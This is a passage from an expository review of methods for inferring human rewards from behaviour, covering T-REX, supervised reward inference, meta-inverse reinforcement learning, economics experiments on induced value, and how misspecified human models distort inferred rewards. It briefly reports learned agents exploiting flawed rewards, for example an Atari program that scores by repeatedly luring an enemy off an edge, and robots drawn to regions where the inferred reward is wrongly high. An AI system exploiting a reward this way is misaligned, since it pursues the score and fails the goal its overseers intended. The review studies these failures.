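They also trained a small language model to score answers to arithmetic problems that require calls to five tools, such as "add" and "divide". Each of five simulated demonstrators used one tool correctly and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The trained model preferred a correct answer to one with a single wrong tool in 64 per cent of cases with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with all five. The Boltzmann model averaged 32 per cent, worse than guessing. The choice of baseline, which wrote "unknown"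 for every tool, may explain much of this result. Subtracting it from the demonstrators' behaviour gives their correct calls a positive weight and their mistakes a negative one. A baseline that isolates errors this well would rarely be available for real people.

### Asking for rankings instead

When their paper came out in 2019, Shah thought that giving the learner more information would probably work better in practice than having it learn biases. Shah's example was T-REX, a method from *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019). Someone ranks demonstrations from worst to best, and a neural network learns a reward for each state so that better demonstrations have higher total rewards. The Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two demonstrations' totals into the probability that one ranks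 above the other.

If one demonstration is ranked above another, the reward cannot be zero everywhere, because the two would tie, and it cannot be the reversed reward, which would put them in the wrong order. The ranking therefore serves the same purpose as the starting point in Algorithm 2, even if all the demonstrations are poor.

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari video games, using 12 demonstrations of each from partly trained programs. A new program trained on the inferred reward beat the best demonstration in seven games. In *Breakout*, it scored 221, against 32 for the best demonstration. In *Hero*, it scored zero, against 13,235. The largest gain was in *Q\*bert*, where it scored 32,346 against 800, but the inferred reward tracked the real score poorly. The program earned points by repeatedly luring an enemy over the edge, so a high score is not always evidence that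 the learner inferred the right reward.

In these tests, the rankings came from the games' own scores, so they were a coarse form of known reward. Brown and colleagues then asked workers on Mechanical Turk to compare videos of the demonstrations. The workers' combined judgements ordered 63 to 88 per cent of pairs correctly, depending on the game. Despite the errors, T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

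A ranking also has to include the right comparisons. Kim and colleagues give an example with one expert, two mediocre people who mostly choose the second-best option, and one person who always chooses the worst. If the ranking only places the first three above the last, the most probable reward function puts all the reward on the second-best option, because two of those three mostly choose it. Comparing the expert with the mediocre pair would correct this. Kim and colleagues can also add comparisons to their own method by requiring one person's reward to exceed another's by at least a stated margin. Any positive margin rules out a reward that is the same everywhere.

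By the time of the AXRP interview in 2020, Shah was "not at all convinced" that the paper would matter for aligning artificial general intelligence. Shah had also come to see Boltzmann rationality as a reasonable default because it gives every action some probability and better actions a higher one, though it would tend to misread systematic mistakes as preferences. Shah thought an AI system would still have to account for human biases at some point. But if the system were designing a city, for example, Shah expected it to learn what people wanted mainly by reading about earlier cities, surveying future residents and checking its plans with whoever had asked for them. Shah expected it to get much less than a fifth of what it needed from watching people attempt the task.

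## Learning the map from behaviour to reward directly

Algorithm 1 first learns a planner, then searches for a reward that explains new behaviour. Schwarzer and colleagues leave out the planner. In their method, *supervised reward inference* (SRI), they train a neural network to predict the reward directly from behaviour, using examples whose rewards are known.

SRI treats behaviour as a sign of what someone wants, whether or not the person is trying to get it. Pointing at a cup doesn't move it, for example, so a learner that models people as reward maximisers has trouble interpreting the gesture. SRI needs only a consistent relationship between what people want and what they do.

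### Training on behaviour and labelled states

The training data cover many tasks, each with a record of a person pursuing a known reward and a list of states labelled with their rewards. The record is a sequence of observations, so the network doesn't need the person's actions as input. The labelled states don't have to appear in the record, and Schwarzer and colleagues think it is often better if they come from elsewhere. A robot that later pursues the inferred reward may go to places the person never visited, and the labels should cover those places too. If the researchers have code for the reward function, they can label as many states as they like with almost no extra work.

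The network has two parts. The *task encoder* condenses all the behaviour on a task into a list of numbers. It uses a transformer, the design behind most language models, to summarise each demonstration, and a second network to merge the summaries. The *reward head* takes this list and a state, and outputs the reward for that state. The encoder runs only once per task, which saves a lot of computation because a robot that learns by trial and error may need the reward at millions of steps.

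Training adjusts both parts together, by gradient descent, to minimise the squared error:

loss = average of (predicted reward for s − true reward for s)²

The average covers all the tasks and their labelled states. After training, the network can infer the reward for a new task in a single pass, without the search that Algorithm 1 requires.

### A person who walks to the mirror image of the goal

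Suppose a person on the row of four squares always walks to the mirror image of the square they want. They walk to the library when they want the bakery at the other end, and to the pavement when they want the doorstep. A learner that assumes optimality sees them at the library and infers that they want the library. No value of β can correct this, just as none could describe someone who mixes up four arrow keys.

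An experimenter can discover the habit by putting a coin on each square in turn and watching where the person goes. SRI uses these examples in reverse. When the input is a walk to the library, the correct output is 1 for the bakery and 0 for the other squares. The network doesn't have to represent why anyone would behave like this.

With only four squares, the network could memorise the answers, but on a street with squares numbered from 0 to 100, it would have to find a rule. If the person walks to 20 when the coin is on 80, and to 65 when it is on 35, both examples fit the rule that the goal is 100 minus the destination. A network that has learned this rule infers a goal of 90 from a walk to 10, even if neither number appeared in training. Other rules also fit these two examples, so in practice the network would need more examples. The value iteration network in Algorithm 1 could hardly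 learn the person's habit, because it passes value between neighbouring squares and has no easy way to move value to the far end of the street.

### When two goals lead to the same behaviour

The mirrored habit causes no problem once the network has learned it, because every goal still leads to different behaviour. Now suppose the person stands on the pavement and points, and they point left whether they want the bakery or the doorstep. Among the training tasks in which they pointed left, the goal was the bakery 60 per cent of the time and the doorstep 40 per cent. The goal was always worth 1 and the other squares 0.

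If the network predicts a reward of p for the bakery whenever the person points left, its average squared error there is

0.6 × (1 − p)² + 0.4 × p²

This is lowest when p is 0.6. By the same calculation, the best prediction for the doorstep is 0.4. The network therefore learns to output the average of the two possible rewards, weighted by how probable each is given the behaviour. Statisticians call this average the *posterior mean*.

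Ramachandran and Amir proved in 2007 that a robot gets the highest expected reward by acting as if the posterior mean were the true reward. As with the routes through lava, this is because a policy's expected reward equals its reward under the average reward function. The result holds even when the mean matches no real person's values, as with 0.6 for the bakery and 0.4 for the doorstep.

In the example, a robot on the pavement with two moves maximises the average reward by walking left twice. It collects 0.4 at the doorstep and 0.6 at the bakery. This route passes through the person's goal and collects 1, whichever goal they had in mind. Stepping left and then waiting at the doorstep would collect only 0.8 on average.

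The mean doesn't show how uncertain the inference is, just as the average lava weight of 0 didn't. A robot that plans for the worst case, as in inverse reward design, needs the range of possible rewards, which SRI doesn't provide.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

Schwarzer and colleagues prove the general result that SRI's inferred reward converges to the posterior mean in every state as the number of training tasks grows. A robot that pursues the inferred reward therefore approaches the highest expected return possible for a learner that has seen only the person's behaviour. This is as good as knowing the true reward in the case of the mirrored walker, but some loss may be unavoidable with the person who points left, because the robot can't tell from the gesture which square they want.

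The link between accurate rewards and good behaviour is a simple bound. If the inferred reward is within δ of the posterior mean in every state, and γ is the discount factor, the robot's expected loss compared with the best policy is at most

2δ / (1 − γ)

The factor of 2 appears because the errors can both make the best policy look worse than it is and make another policy look better. With γ at 0.9, the value in the paper's robot experiments, an error of at most 0.01 in every state reduces the total discounted reward by at most 0.2.

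This bound depends on the largest error in any state, whereas training reduces the average error. A network could be accurate on average but badly wrong in a few states, and a robot seeking reward might go straight to those states. Two of the theorem's assumptions rule this out. The labelled states must be able to fall anywhere the robot could go, and a single limit must apply to how sharply any candidate network's output can change between similar inputs. The proof also assumes that rewards are bounded and continuous, that some candidate network can represent the posterior mean, and that training finds the network with the lowest possible loss. Training rarely guarantees the lowest possible loss in practice, and the theorem doesn't specify how many tasks are enough.

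The most demanding assumption is that behaviour and rewards come from the same distribution in training and in use. This requires, among other things, that people express their wants in the same way. If a network trained on the mirrored walker is given the behaviour of someone who walks straight to the goal, it will infer the wrong end of the street every time, and its output will not reveal the mistake.

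The rewards must also be about as common as they were in training. Suppose that 90 per cent of the new people who point left want the doorstep. They point as people did before, so the network still predicts 0.6 for the bakery and 0.4 for the doorstep. The robot walks left twice and collects 1, whereas waiting at the doorstep would have collected 1.8 on average. A planner describes how people behave under a given reward, so an observer with a planner can combine it with new odds on the rewards. SRI merges the planner and the odds during training, so the odds cannot be replaced separately.

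### Tests on a simulated robot arm

The experiments used Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In the "reach" task, the arm has to move its hand to a goal. In the "pick-and-place" task, it has to pick up an object and carry it to a goal. The location of the goal varied from task to task. The researchers wrote programs that indicated the goal in several unhelpful ways:

| Behaviour | What the arm does |
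|---|---|
| Noisy | Heads for the goal, but in a set share of steps (87 per cent in one experiment) heads for a random place instead |
| Mirrored | Goes straight to a point offset from the goal, in the extreme case its mirror image |
| Circling | Draws a circle around the mirror image of the goal |
| Gesture | Reaches towards the goal without ever touching the object |

Circling is harder to interpret than it looks because the average of the arm's positions doesn't give the centre when the arm can't reach the far side of the circle.

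The standard training set had 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each. It included 100 demonstrations per task for gestures and noisy behaviour, 10 for circling and one for mirrored behaviour, which never varies. After training, the researchers inferred rewards for new tasks, trained a policy on each inferred reward and measured how close it kept to the goal. A score of 0 means the policy was no closer on average than at the start, and 1 means it was at the goal throughout. Even an excellent policy scores below 1, because it takes time to reach the goal.

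On pick-and-place, SRI scored 0.822 from gestures alone, compared with 0.903 for policies trained on the true reward. Three imitation methods scored 0 or less, but the comparison is unfair to them because they had no tasks with known rewards to learn from, and even a perfect copy of the gesture would not have moved the object.

The gestures also only had to convey the goal's location, which three coordinates can specify. The rules that reward the arm for gripping and carrying the object were the same in every task, so the network could learn them from the labels. The experiment shows that a gesture can complete a reward whose general form the network has already learned, but not that pointing can communicate a new kind of task.

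SRI worked better with consistently wrong behaviour than with very noisy behaviour, as the theorem suggests. On the reach task, it scored 0.93 from circling behaviour, close to the 0.96 of policies trained on the true reward. It could also infer the reward from a single noisy demonstration, but only after training on 1,280 other tasks.

#### Smaller training sets

With less training data (80 training tasks and 100 labelled states for each), SRI still scored 0.50 on the reach task but fell to 0.02 on pick-and-place, which is almost no progress towards the goal. With 1,000 labels for each of the 80 tasks, it scored 0.79 on reach. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that people could collect enough data by hand for simple tasks, and the reach results give some support to this.

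Adding tasks helped more than adding labels. On the reach task, 128,000 labels spread over 1,280 tasks gave a score of 0.86, while 800,000 labels spread over 80 tasks gave 0.81. This is a problem for training on real people, because each extra task requires new demonstrations, which are harder to collect than labels.

#### Rewards that a robot can exploit

Most of SRI's failures came from gaps in the labelled states. In a region without labels, the inferred reward is a guess. If the guess is too high, the robot may settle there, because reinforcement learning trains it to seek high reward.

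Pick-and-place was especially vulnerable because its reward combines a large bonus for success with smaller amounts for intermediate steps, such as gripping the object. Squared error weights large mistakes most heavily, so the network fitted the bonus at the expense of the smaller amounts, and policies trained on the learned reward often never gripped the object. The researchers therefore gradually increased the proportion of pick-and-place states in the training data from 5 to 20 per cent. The bonus also begins abruptly at the goal, so the task doesn't meet the theorem's requirement that rewards be continuous.

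Imitation methods can limit such failures by keeping the robot close to what the demonstrator did, but this doesn't help if the demonstrator drew circles in the wrong place. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest, but did not test, keeping the robot near the labelled states instead, or labelling the states it visits and training again.

### Rerunning the grid benchmark

In the revised 2026 version of their paper, Schwarzer and colleagues also compared SRI with Algorithm 1 on the grids that Shah and colleagues had used. That benchmark supplies complete policies, so they changed the network to take the demonstrator's action probabilities on every square, along with the walls, and output a reward for the whole grid at once. They trained it on 5,000 grids, used another 2,000 to decide when to stop, and tested it on 1,000 more. They repeated the experiment 30 times and reran the older methods with the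 original code as far as possible.

SRI scored close to the maximum for all twelve kinds of demonstrator, and at least as well as Algorithm 1 on each. Schwarzer and colleagues conjecture that it did better because it learns to infer the reward directly, instead of searching for one through an imperfect approximation of the demonstrator. SRI lacks Algorithm 1's built-in knowledge of planning, but 5,000 examples may be enough to make up for that.

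This fits the evidence from 2019 that a neural planner loses some accuracy even when the demonstrator is optimal. But the experiment doesn't exclude another explanation. All the grids had seven squares with rewards, placed by the same random process, so SRI could learn from its training examples what a typical reward looks like. Algorithm 1 started each search from a guess and could put any value on any square. Some of SRI's advantage may therefore come from what it learned about typical rewards. Testing both methods on grids with, say, 20 rewards instead of seven could show how much. The two methods also used different kinds of network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of skipping the planner.

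### Predicting goals or actions instead

Schwarzer and colleagues also trained networks to predict something other than rewards from behaviour, testing two variants on the robot arm. One predicts the coordinates of the goal and passes them to a controller that comes with Meta-World. The other predicts the best action in each state, so it needs training examples labelled with actions, which the same controller supplied. The table shows their scores on pick-and-place when the demonstrator drew circles. Policies trained on the true reward scored 0.90.

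| Training tasks | Predicting rewards, 100 labels per task | Predicting rewards, 10,000 labels per task | Predicting actions, 100 labels per task | Predicting the goal, one label per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 320 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 80 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

Predicting rewards worked about as well as predicting goals or actions when there was plenty of data, but far worse when there was little. The researchers' explanation is that a small error in a predicted goal puts the object slightly off target, and an error in an action has a similarly modest effect, but a small error in a reward can change which policy is best, so the robot may do something entirely different.

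The variants also had more help. Training a network to predict goals requires knowing that tasks differ only in their goal location, and having a controller that can already reach any goal. Nobody has such a description for most of what people want. A reward label only requires a judgement about how good a state is, while action labels require someone who knows the best action in every state, down to the movement of the joints. A robot trained on action labels also cannot become better than that person at the task.

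Rewards are also more useful than instructions if the world changes. Suppose a person wants to get to the bakery, and after the network has inferred this, builders fence off the pavement beside the doorstep and open an alley behind the houses. An instruction to step left would now lead a robot into the fence, but a reward of 1 at the bakery is still correct, and the robot can use it to find the way through the alley.

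Schwarzer and colleagues did not test this, but Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019) had already done so with a different method in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*. In one task, a point has to get round a barrier to reach a goal. After a single demonstration with a new goal, policies trained to imitate the expert scored between −6.7 and −7.7, close to the expert's −5.2. When the researchers moved the barrier to the other side of the maze, these policies still took the old route and scored about −29. A new policy trained on the inferred reward scored −9.0, against −5.4 for an expert. In another task, the researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot after the demonstration. The imitation policies scored below zero, while a policy trained on the inferred reward scored 153, against the expert's 331.

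### Pooling tasks without known rewards

Yu and colleagues inferred rewards without using any tasks with known rewards. Their method, a form of *meta-inverse reinforcement learning* (meta-IRL), pools demonstrations of many related tasks so that it can infer the reward for a new task from very few demonstrations.

Their network is laid out much like SRI's. One part condenses a demonstration into a short code, and another takes a state, an action and the code, and outputs a reward. The training differs because there are no reward labels. Instead, the method trains a policy on its current estimate of the reward, then adjusts the estimate until the policy's behaviour is hard to distinguish from the demonstrations. A network trained only this way could ignore the code and learn a single reward for all the tasks, so Yu and colleagues add a term to the training objective that favours rewards for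 which the code can be recovered from the resulting behaviour. The method also doesn't need labels showing which demonstrations belong to the same task.

Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took another approach. They looked for a good starting point, θ, for the weights of a reward network. For each training task, the method takes a step of ordinary IRL from that starting point using some of the demonstrations:

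φ = θ − α × gradient of the IRL loss on those demonstrations

Here α is the step size and φ holds the adjusted weights. The method then checks how well φ explains other demonstrations of the same task, and changes θ to improve this fit across all the training tasks. For a new task, it starts from θ and takes up to about 20 steps. Since the weights can't move far in so few steps, θ acts like a prior that favours the kinds of reward seen in training.

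Xu and colleagues tested this in simulated houses, where an agent had to find objects and sometimes carry them to another room. They trained on 1,004 tasks and gave the agent five demonstrations of each new one. On carrying tasks in unseen houses, the agent succeeded 56 per cent of the time with the inferred rewards, compared with 48 per cent for IRL that learned each task from scratch. Pre-training one reward on all the tasks together and then adjusting it gave 38 per cent, so pooling tasks can do harm if the method doesn't prepare for differences between them. On an easier set of map-like tasks, learning from scratch caught up with 20 demonstrations, so the benefit was greatest when demonstrations were scarce.

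Both methods assume that the demonstrators are good at their tasks. Xu and colleagues model them as Boltzmann-rational over whole routes, while Yu and colleagues make an equivalent assumption and use experts trained on the true rewards. Later work also assumes skilled demonstrators. For example, *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) assumes that an expert policy produced each task's demonstrations.

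More tasks don't help if this assumption is false. From a thousand walks by the person who goes to the mirror image of the goal, meta-IRL would correctly learn that people on this street want to be in one particular place at a time. That is useful, but meta-IRL would also place every goal at the wrong end of the street, and each new walk would fit that conclusion as well as the previous walks did.

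Pooled demonstrations can teach a learner which rewards are plausible, but not how people go wrong in pursuing them. Knowing which rewards are plausible may be enough for a task that people do well, such as finding their way round a house, and skilled demonstrations are easier to collect than thousands of labelled states. The labels are worth collecting when people's behaviour is consistently misleading, or when it isn't an attempt at the task, as with a gesture.

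## Whether the training rewards are known and the person plans alike elsewhere

Every method that learns from known-reward tasks, from fitting β to supervised reward inference, assumes that people pursue the reward the researchers wrote down and that they plan the same way on tasks where the reward is unknown. Simulated demonstrators satisfy both assumptions by construction. Whether real people do is an empirical question, and economists and psychologists have collected evidence on both assumptions, mostly for other purposes.

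### Getting people to pursue a chosen reward

Researchers can tell participants what to aim for and use points to specify how much each outcome counts. Neither gives participants a reason to care, so economists usually pay them. The economist Vernon Smith called this *inducing* value in *Experimental economics* (1976). Suppose a participant buys units of an imaginary good, and the experimenter promises to pay $3 for the first unit and $2 for the second. The good is useless in itself, so each unit should be worth exactly what the experimenter will pay for it. The theory assumes that people prefer more money to less when choosing more has no drawback.

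Choosing usually takes some effort, such as following an auction, as Smith acknowledged in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory* (1980). Participants may also enjoy the game or care about what others earn. The experimenter therefore sets the gross value of each choice but does not observe its net value. Smith called this a "principle of indeterminacy", and thought that good design could often avoid the problem. In the paper's market experiments, participants received 5 cents per trade on top of their profits, which helped to compensate them for the effort, and knew only their own payments, so they could not compare earnings. Smith thought unpaid points could work if people enjoyed scoring highly, but expected the results to depend more on the experimenter, the participants and the complexity of the task.

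A method that learns a planner treats every departure from the best-paid choice as evidence of how the person plans. A few cents' worth of unmeasured effort therefore matters more for this method than for a study of market prices, where it may not matter.

#### Paying in lottery tickets

Another drawback of money is that twice as much may not be twice as good. Suppose someone values an amount of money at its square root. A guaranteed €1 is worth 1 to them and an even chance of €3 or nothing is worth about 0.87, so they sensibly take the €1. A learner that treats euros as the reward would wrongly record this choice as a bias, because the gamble pays €1.50 on average.

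Lottery tickets avoid this problem in theory. In an experiment by Roth and Malouf (1979), in *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining*, players bargained over tickets that set their chances of winning a fixed prize. If u is the value a person places on each outcome, then n tickets out of 100 are worth

(n / 100) × u(prize) + (1 − n / 100) × u(nothing)

This rises linearly with n, whatever the person's attitude to money. As Filan pointed out to Shah, two tickets are therefore twice as good as one, until the person holds all the tickets. A person who treats a 50% chance of 30 tickets as equivalent to 15 tickets should always choose the gamble that gives more tickets on average.

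Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether paying people in lottery tickets leads them to maximise their average payoff. In *Money Does Not Induce Risk Neutral Behavior*, Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink (1999) found that participants paid in tickets departed further from maximising their average payoff than participants paid in money, and that the gap widened when participants had easy access to the averages. In *Inducing Risk Neutral Preferences with Binary Lotteries*, Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2013) used a simpler design and found that tickets moved people significantly towards maximising the average.

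Oechssler and Sofianos (2019), in *The Binary Lottery Procedure does not induce risk neutrality*, gave 119 people two standard tests of attitudes to risk and paid them in lottery tickets, each worth a 1 per cent chance of €5. Only 34 per cent maximised their average number of tickets in the first test, 17 per cent in the second and 10 per cent in both. Choices in the second test did not differ detectably from those of 947 people who had taken it for money in the same laboratory.

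The stakes were low, since picking the safest gamble instead of the best one in the first test cost six tickets on average, or about 30 cents. But carelessness alone would not explain why 58 per cent of participants erred towards caution and only 8 per cent towards risk.

The procedure failed for an economist who wants participants to ignore risk, but the result is ambiguous for a learner. If participants want only the prize, the tickets did set the reward, and the caution is a planning bias that known-reward tasks are meant to reveal. If participants dislike not knowing how many tickets they will get, the caution is part of what they want. The choices are the same in both cases, so someone has to decide between these explanations before fitting the planner. Oechssler and Sofianos also mention the option of paying the average result of many draws from the chosen gamble. Most people maximised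 the average in an experiment that did this, but averaging removes most of the risk and doesn't show which explanation is right.

### When a preference looks like a bias

Suppose participants choose between boxes that contain different numbers of coins and take different times to open. The researchers treat the coins as the reward. One participant also wants to finish early, and would give up a coin to save a minute. Offered 3 coins after one minute or 5 coins after four minutes, they value the quick box at 2 and the slow one at 1. With β at 1, they take the quick box 73 per cent of the time. After many such choices, the researchers find that one formula fits perfectly:

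log-odds of A over B = (coins in A − coins in B) − (minutes for A − minutes for B)

Because the researchers count only coins as reward, they have to attribute any effect of time on the participant's choices to the planner. They conclude that the participant is irrationally impatient and plans as if each minute cost a coin.

On the next task, the rewards are unknown. The person can order a plain loaf, ready in two minutes, or a seeded loaf, ready in six. They order the plain loaf 88 per cent of the time, so the log-odds are 2. The learned planner predicts log-odds of 4 from impatience alone, because the plain loaf is four minutes quicker, so the learner correctly infers that the seeded loaf is worth 2 coins more. It then corrects for the supposed bias and orders the seeded loaf every time. The person gets bread worth 2 coins more but loses time worth 4 coins. A learner that treated the choices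 as unbiased would have ordered the plain loaf.

More data of the same kind cannot reveal the error, because an impatient person who values only coins makes the same choices as a patient person who values their time. A different experiment might reveal it, such as one where everyone has to stay until a fixed hour, even if they open the quick box. A participant who then switches to the slow box probably chose the quick one before just to go home early. But researchers have to suspect a particular motive before they can design an experiment to remove it.

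### The same people on different tasks

Smith held that economists' laboratory findings also apply elsewhere under similar conditions, but that only evidence could show how far a pattern of behaviour extends. One way to get such evidence is to measure the same people on several tasks.

In *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) had 291 people aged 8 to 30 do three learning tasks in one session. In the first, participants learned which of two flowers each of four butterflies preferred, and a correct choice earned a reward only 70 per cent of the time. In the second, they looked for coins in two boxes, and the coins sometimes switched boxes. In the third, they learned which of three buttons went with each of up to five items, and the feedback was always accurate.

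The researchers fitted a model of learning to each person on each task. One parameter, the learning rate after a success, is how far a single success moves the person's estimate of a choice's value. It averaged 0.22 in the butterfly task, 0.77 in the box task and 0.07 in the button task. All four parameters they compared varied more between tasks than between people.

People who learn faster than others on one task might also learn faster on another. The table shows how well a person's result on one task predicted their result on another, after allowing for age. Zero means no relationship, and a dash means the researchers did not estimate that number for both tasks.

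| | Butterflies and boxes | Butterflies and buttons | Boxes and buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness of choices | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Learning rate after success | 0.13 | 0.23 | −0.07 |
| Learning rate after failure | – | – | −0.12 |
| Forgetting | – | 0.10 | – |

Only the figures of 0.13 and above are statistically significant. Measurement error would lower all the figures even if people were perfectly consistent, so the researchers also simulated people who used identical settings on every task. In most comparisons, real people were significantly less consistent than the simulated ones. Only the pairs that include the butterfly task show a significant relationship, and that task has more in common with each of the other two than they have with each other. This is weak support for the idea that planners carry over between similar tasks, because the study had only three tasks.

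The results are stronger evidence against transferring a fitted parameter value than against the idea of a stable planner. A planner takes the world model as an input, so a person who learns quickly when the boxes keep changing and slowly when nothing changes may be following a single sensible rule. To learn that rule, a reward-inference algorithm would need known-reward tasks that differ in how often the world changes. If it were trained only on the box task, it would apply a learning rate of 0.77 in settings where people use a much lower one.

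Researchers have collected far more data on attitudes to risk. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined 358 measures from 579,114 people. The average correlation between two measures was 0.17. Of these measures, behavioural tests, such as choices between gambles, are the most similar to known-reward tasks. They correlated at 0.20 with one another and at about 0.1 or less with self-reports.

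The behavioural tests also had an average reliability of only 0.25, so random error produced three-quarters of the differences between people. Two such tests would be expected to correlate at no more than about 0.25 even if they measured the same trait, so people may be much more consistent than the correlation of 0.20 suggests. Bagaïni and colleagues doubt that unreliability is the main explanation, because it accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in the correlations. Either way, one short test is weak evidence of how a particular person will plan elsewhere.

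In 2017, Frey and colleagues combined 39 measures of risk-taking, including questionnaires and behavioural tests. According to *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used*, a general tendency to take risks accounted for 61 per cent of the variation their model explained. Seven narrower tendencies, one of them specific to lottery choices, accounted for the rest. Among 109 people retested after six months, the general tendency had a reliability of 0.85, higher than that of the behavioural tests. So a learner would probably gain more from many different known-reward tasks than from repeating one many times.

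Correlations show only whether people who have more of a bias than others on one task also have more of it on the other. If everyone had the same bias to the same degree, it could carry over perfectly without producing any correlation. A learner that fits one planner to a whole population relies on such shared biases, so low correlations are less of a problem for it. But the average learning rates in Eckstein's study changed greatly from task to task, so averages do not always carry over either.

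### People who are still learning

People's planning can also change while they are being observed, particularly if the known-reward tasks are new to them. Feedback on those tasks may even remove the bias researchers are trying to measure.

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated demonstrators on a 5-by-5 grid who began without knowing what any action was worth and updated their estimates after each attempt. There were 25 possible rewards, so the true one started with a probability of 4 per cent. After 181 demonstrations, a learner that assumed the demonstrator's policy never changed still gave the true reward a probability barely above 4 per cent. The earliest demonstrations were the most misleading, which supports the common approach of letting participants practise before recording them.

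It helped to model the demonstrator as someone who is learning, even when the details of the model were wrong. Giles and Chan used a family of learning rules indexed by a number from 0 to 1. When the demonstrator's number was 0.5, a system inferring the reward gave the true reward a probability of at least 20 per cent if it assumed any value from 0 to 0.8.

A beginner can reveal more about their preferences than an expert. For example, a machine might have two buttons, each equally likely to produce an apple or a banana. An expert knows that the buttons make no difference, so their choices reveal nothing about which fruit they like. A beginner who gets an apple will tend to press the same button again if they like apples and the other one if they don't.

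Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, prove limits on what such behaviour can reveal. If the observer knows only that the person's average loss per choice shrinks towards zero, the observer can do nearly as well as the person by copying their latest choice, but no method is guaranteed to find out how much better the best option is than the others. For example, someone who has learned to pick the best loaf every time behaves the same whether that loaf is worth one coin more than the others or ten.

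If the person instead settles into Boltzmann-rational behaviour, they keep making mistakes, but they make a mistake less often the more reward it loses. The observer can then recover the rewards from how often the person chooses each option, given β and a fixed total for the rewards. The observer might estimate β from tasks with known rewards, but the estimate would probably be too low if the person was still learning those tasks.

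### What counts as a similar task

Shah and colleagues claim only that people plan in the same way in sufficiently similar environments, and they expect biases to differ between kinds of task. A low correlation between a box task and a memory task therefore doesn't refute their claim. But to use the assumption, a researcher has to know in advance which tasks are similar enough.

As Shah told Filan, the assumption that a person plans the same way in other tasks has no formal definition and relies on a preference for simple planners. But that preference doesn't determine which situations a bias applies to. A planner that is careless when hurried and careful otherwise is also simple, and a learner that has seen only hurried people has no evidence that they are careful at other times.

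Comparing the descriptions of two tasks does not establish whether a person plans the same way in both. Adding a clock to a grid may change how people plan even though every square stays the same, while recolouring the whole grid may have no effect. The two tasks need to bring out the same biases, and a researcher who already knew whether they did would have little need to learn the planner.

Shah's experiments avoided the difficulty because the same random process generated all the grids, and moves had the same effects on each. Schwarzer and colleagues' theorem assumes an exact form of this similarity, in which the training tasks and later tasks come from the same distribution. Outside an experiment, however, nobody draws a person's tasks from the researchers' distribution.

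### Checking the planner on a held-out task

Researchers can test whether a planner carries over to new tasks by holding out some of the tasks with known rewards. They fit the planner on the rest, infer the rewards of the held-out tasks, and measure how much true reward a policy collects when trained on each inferred reward. Predictive accuracy can't replace this measurement, because in Shah's experiments the best predictions came with nearly worthless inferred rewards. They should also run the test with a standard assumption, such as Boltzmann rationality, because a learned planner is useful only if it does better.

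The result depends on which tasks researchers hold out. Ghosal and colleagues left out one reward function at a time on the same grid, so they tested transfer to new rewards but not to new kinds of task. Holding out every task with a time limit, for example, would be a harder test. The number of held-out tasks matters too. If a planner succeeds on all 20, its failure rate on similarly chosen tasks could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

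The check also relies on the known rewards being correct. The participant who wanted to finish early would pass it. Suppose the held-out boxes contain 4 coins after two minutes and 6 coins after six minutes. The participant takes the quick box 88 per cent of the time, and the learner correctly infers that the slow box contains 2 more coins. The researchers count this as a success because they score the inference with the same reward that left out the participant's time.

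When nobody can state a task's reward, researchers have nothing to compare the inferred reward with. Such tasks also differ systematically from the ones researchers can check. Tasks with known rewards tend to be short, with clear rules and quick feedback, unlike choosing a career or designing a city. Researchers could hold out tasks that are less and less like the training tasks and measure how quickly the errors grow. If the errors grow quickly, there is good reason not to use the planner on tasks that differ even more. Slow growth makes it more reasonable to apply the planner to a task with no known reward, but doing so still rests on a judgement that the person plans the same way in tasks researchers cannot check.

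## When model errors are tolerable and inferred rewards carry over

No planner learned from known-reward tasks will match a person exactly. If small errors in the planner cause only small errors in the inferred reward, researchers can tolerate them, and better planners will give better rewards. If a small error can make the inferred reward badly wrong, the approach is unreliable. Even with a perfect planner, a reward that explains someone's behaviour in one environment may lead to the wrong behaviour in another.

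### A tiny bias that reverses the reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan's *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* compares the policy predicted by a learner's model of a person with the policy the person follows, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two are identical. The learner picks the reward that makes the observed actions most probable under its model.

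They prove that if actions can vary continuously, a tiny divergence between the model and the person can lead to a huge error in the inferred reward. For any model, any set of observed actions and any limit on the divergence, there is a possible person who stays within that limit in every state and under every reward, yet for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

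The example is essentially a person choosing a setting from 0 to 1 on a dial. Their preference is described by a number θ. If θ is near 0, they like low settings, and if it is near 1, they like high ones. The learner assumes Boltzmann rationality, sees the person choose 1, and infers that θ is about 1. But the person's true θ is almost 0, and at that value they greatly overrate a narrow range of settings around 1.

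The sliver can be so narrow that the person's policy hardly differs from the model's, but then the person rarely chooses a setting inside it. By a standard inequality, a divergence of ε changes the probability of any set of actions by at most √(ε/2). If the divergence is 0.0002, the quirk makes the person at most one percentage point more likely to choose a setting inside the sliver. The theorem requires each observed action to be the person's single most probable one, but on a continuous dial even the most probable setting can be a rare choice. Hong and colleagues accept that the construction is adversarial and unlikely to arise in practice.

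### When the reward error stays in proportion

Their second theorem gives a condition under which a better model guarantees a better reward:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × divergence

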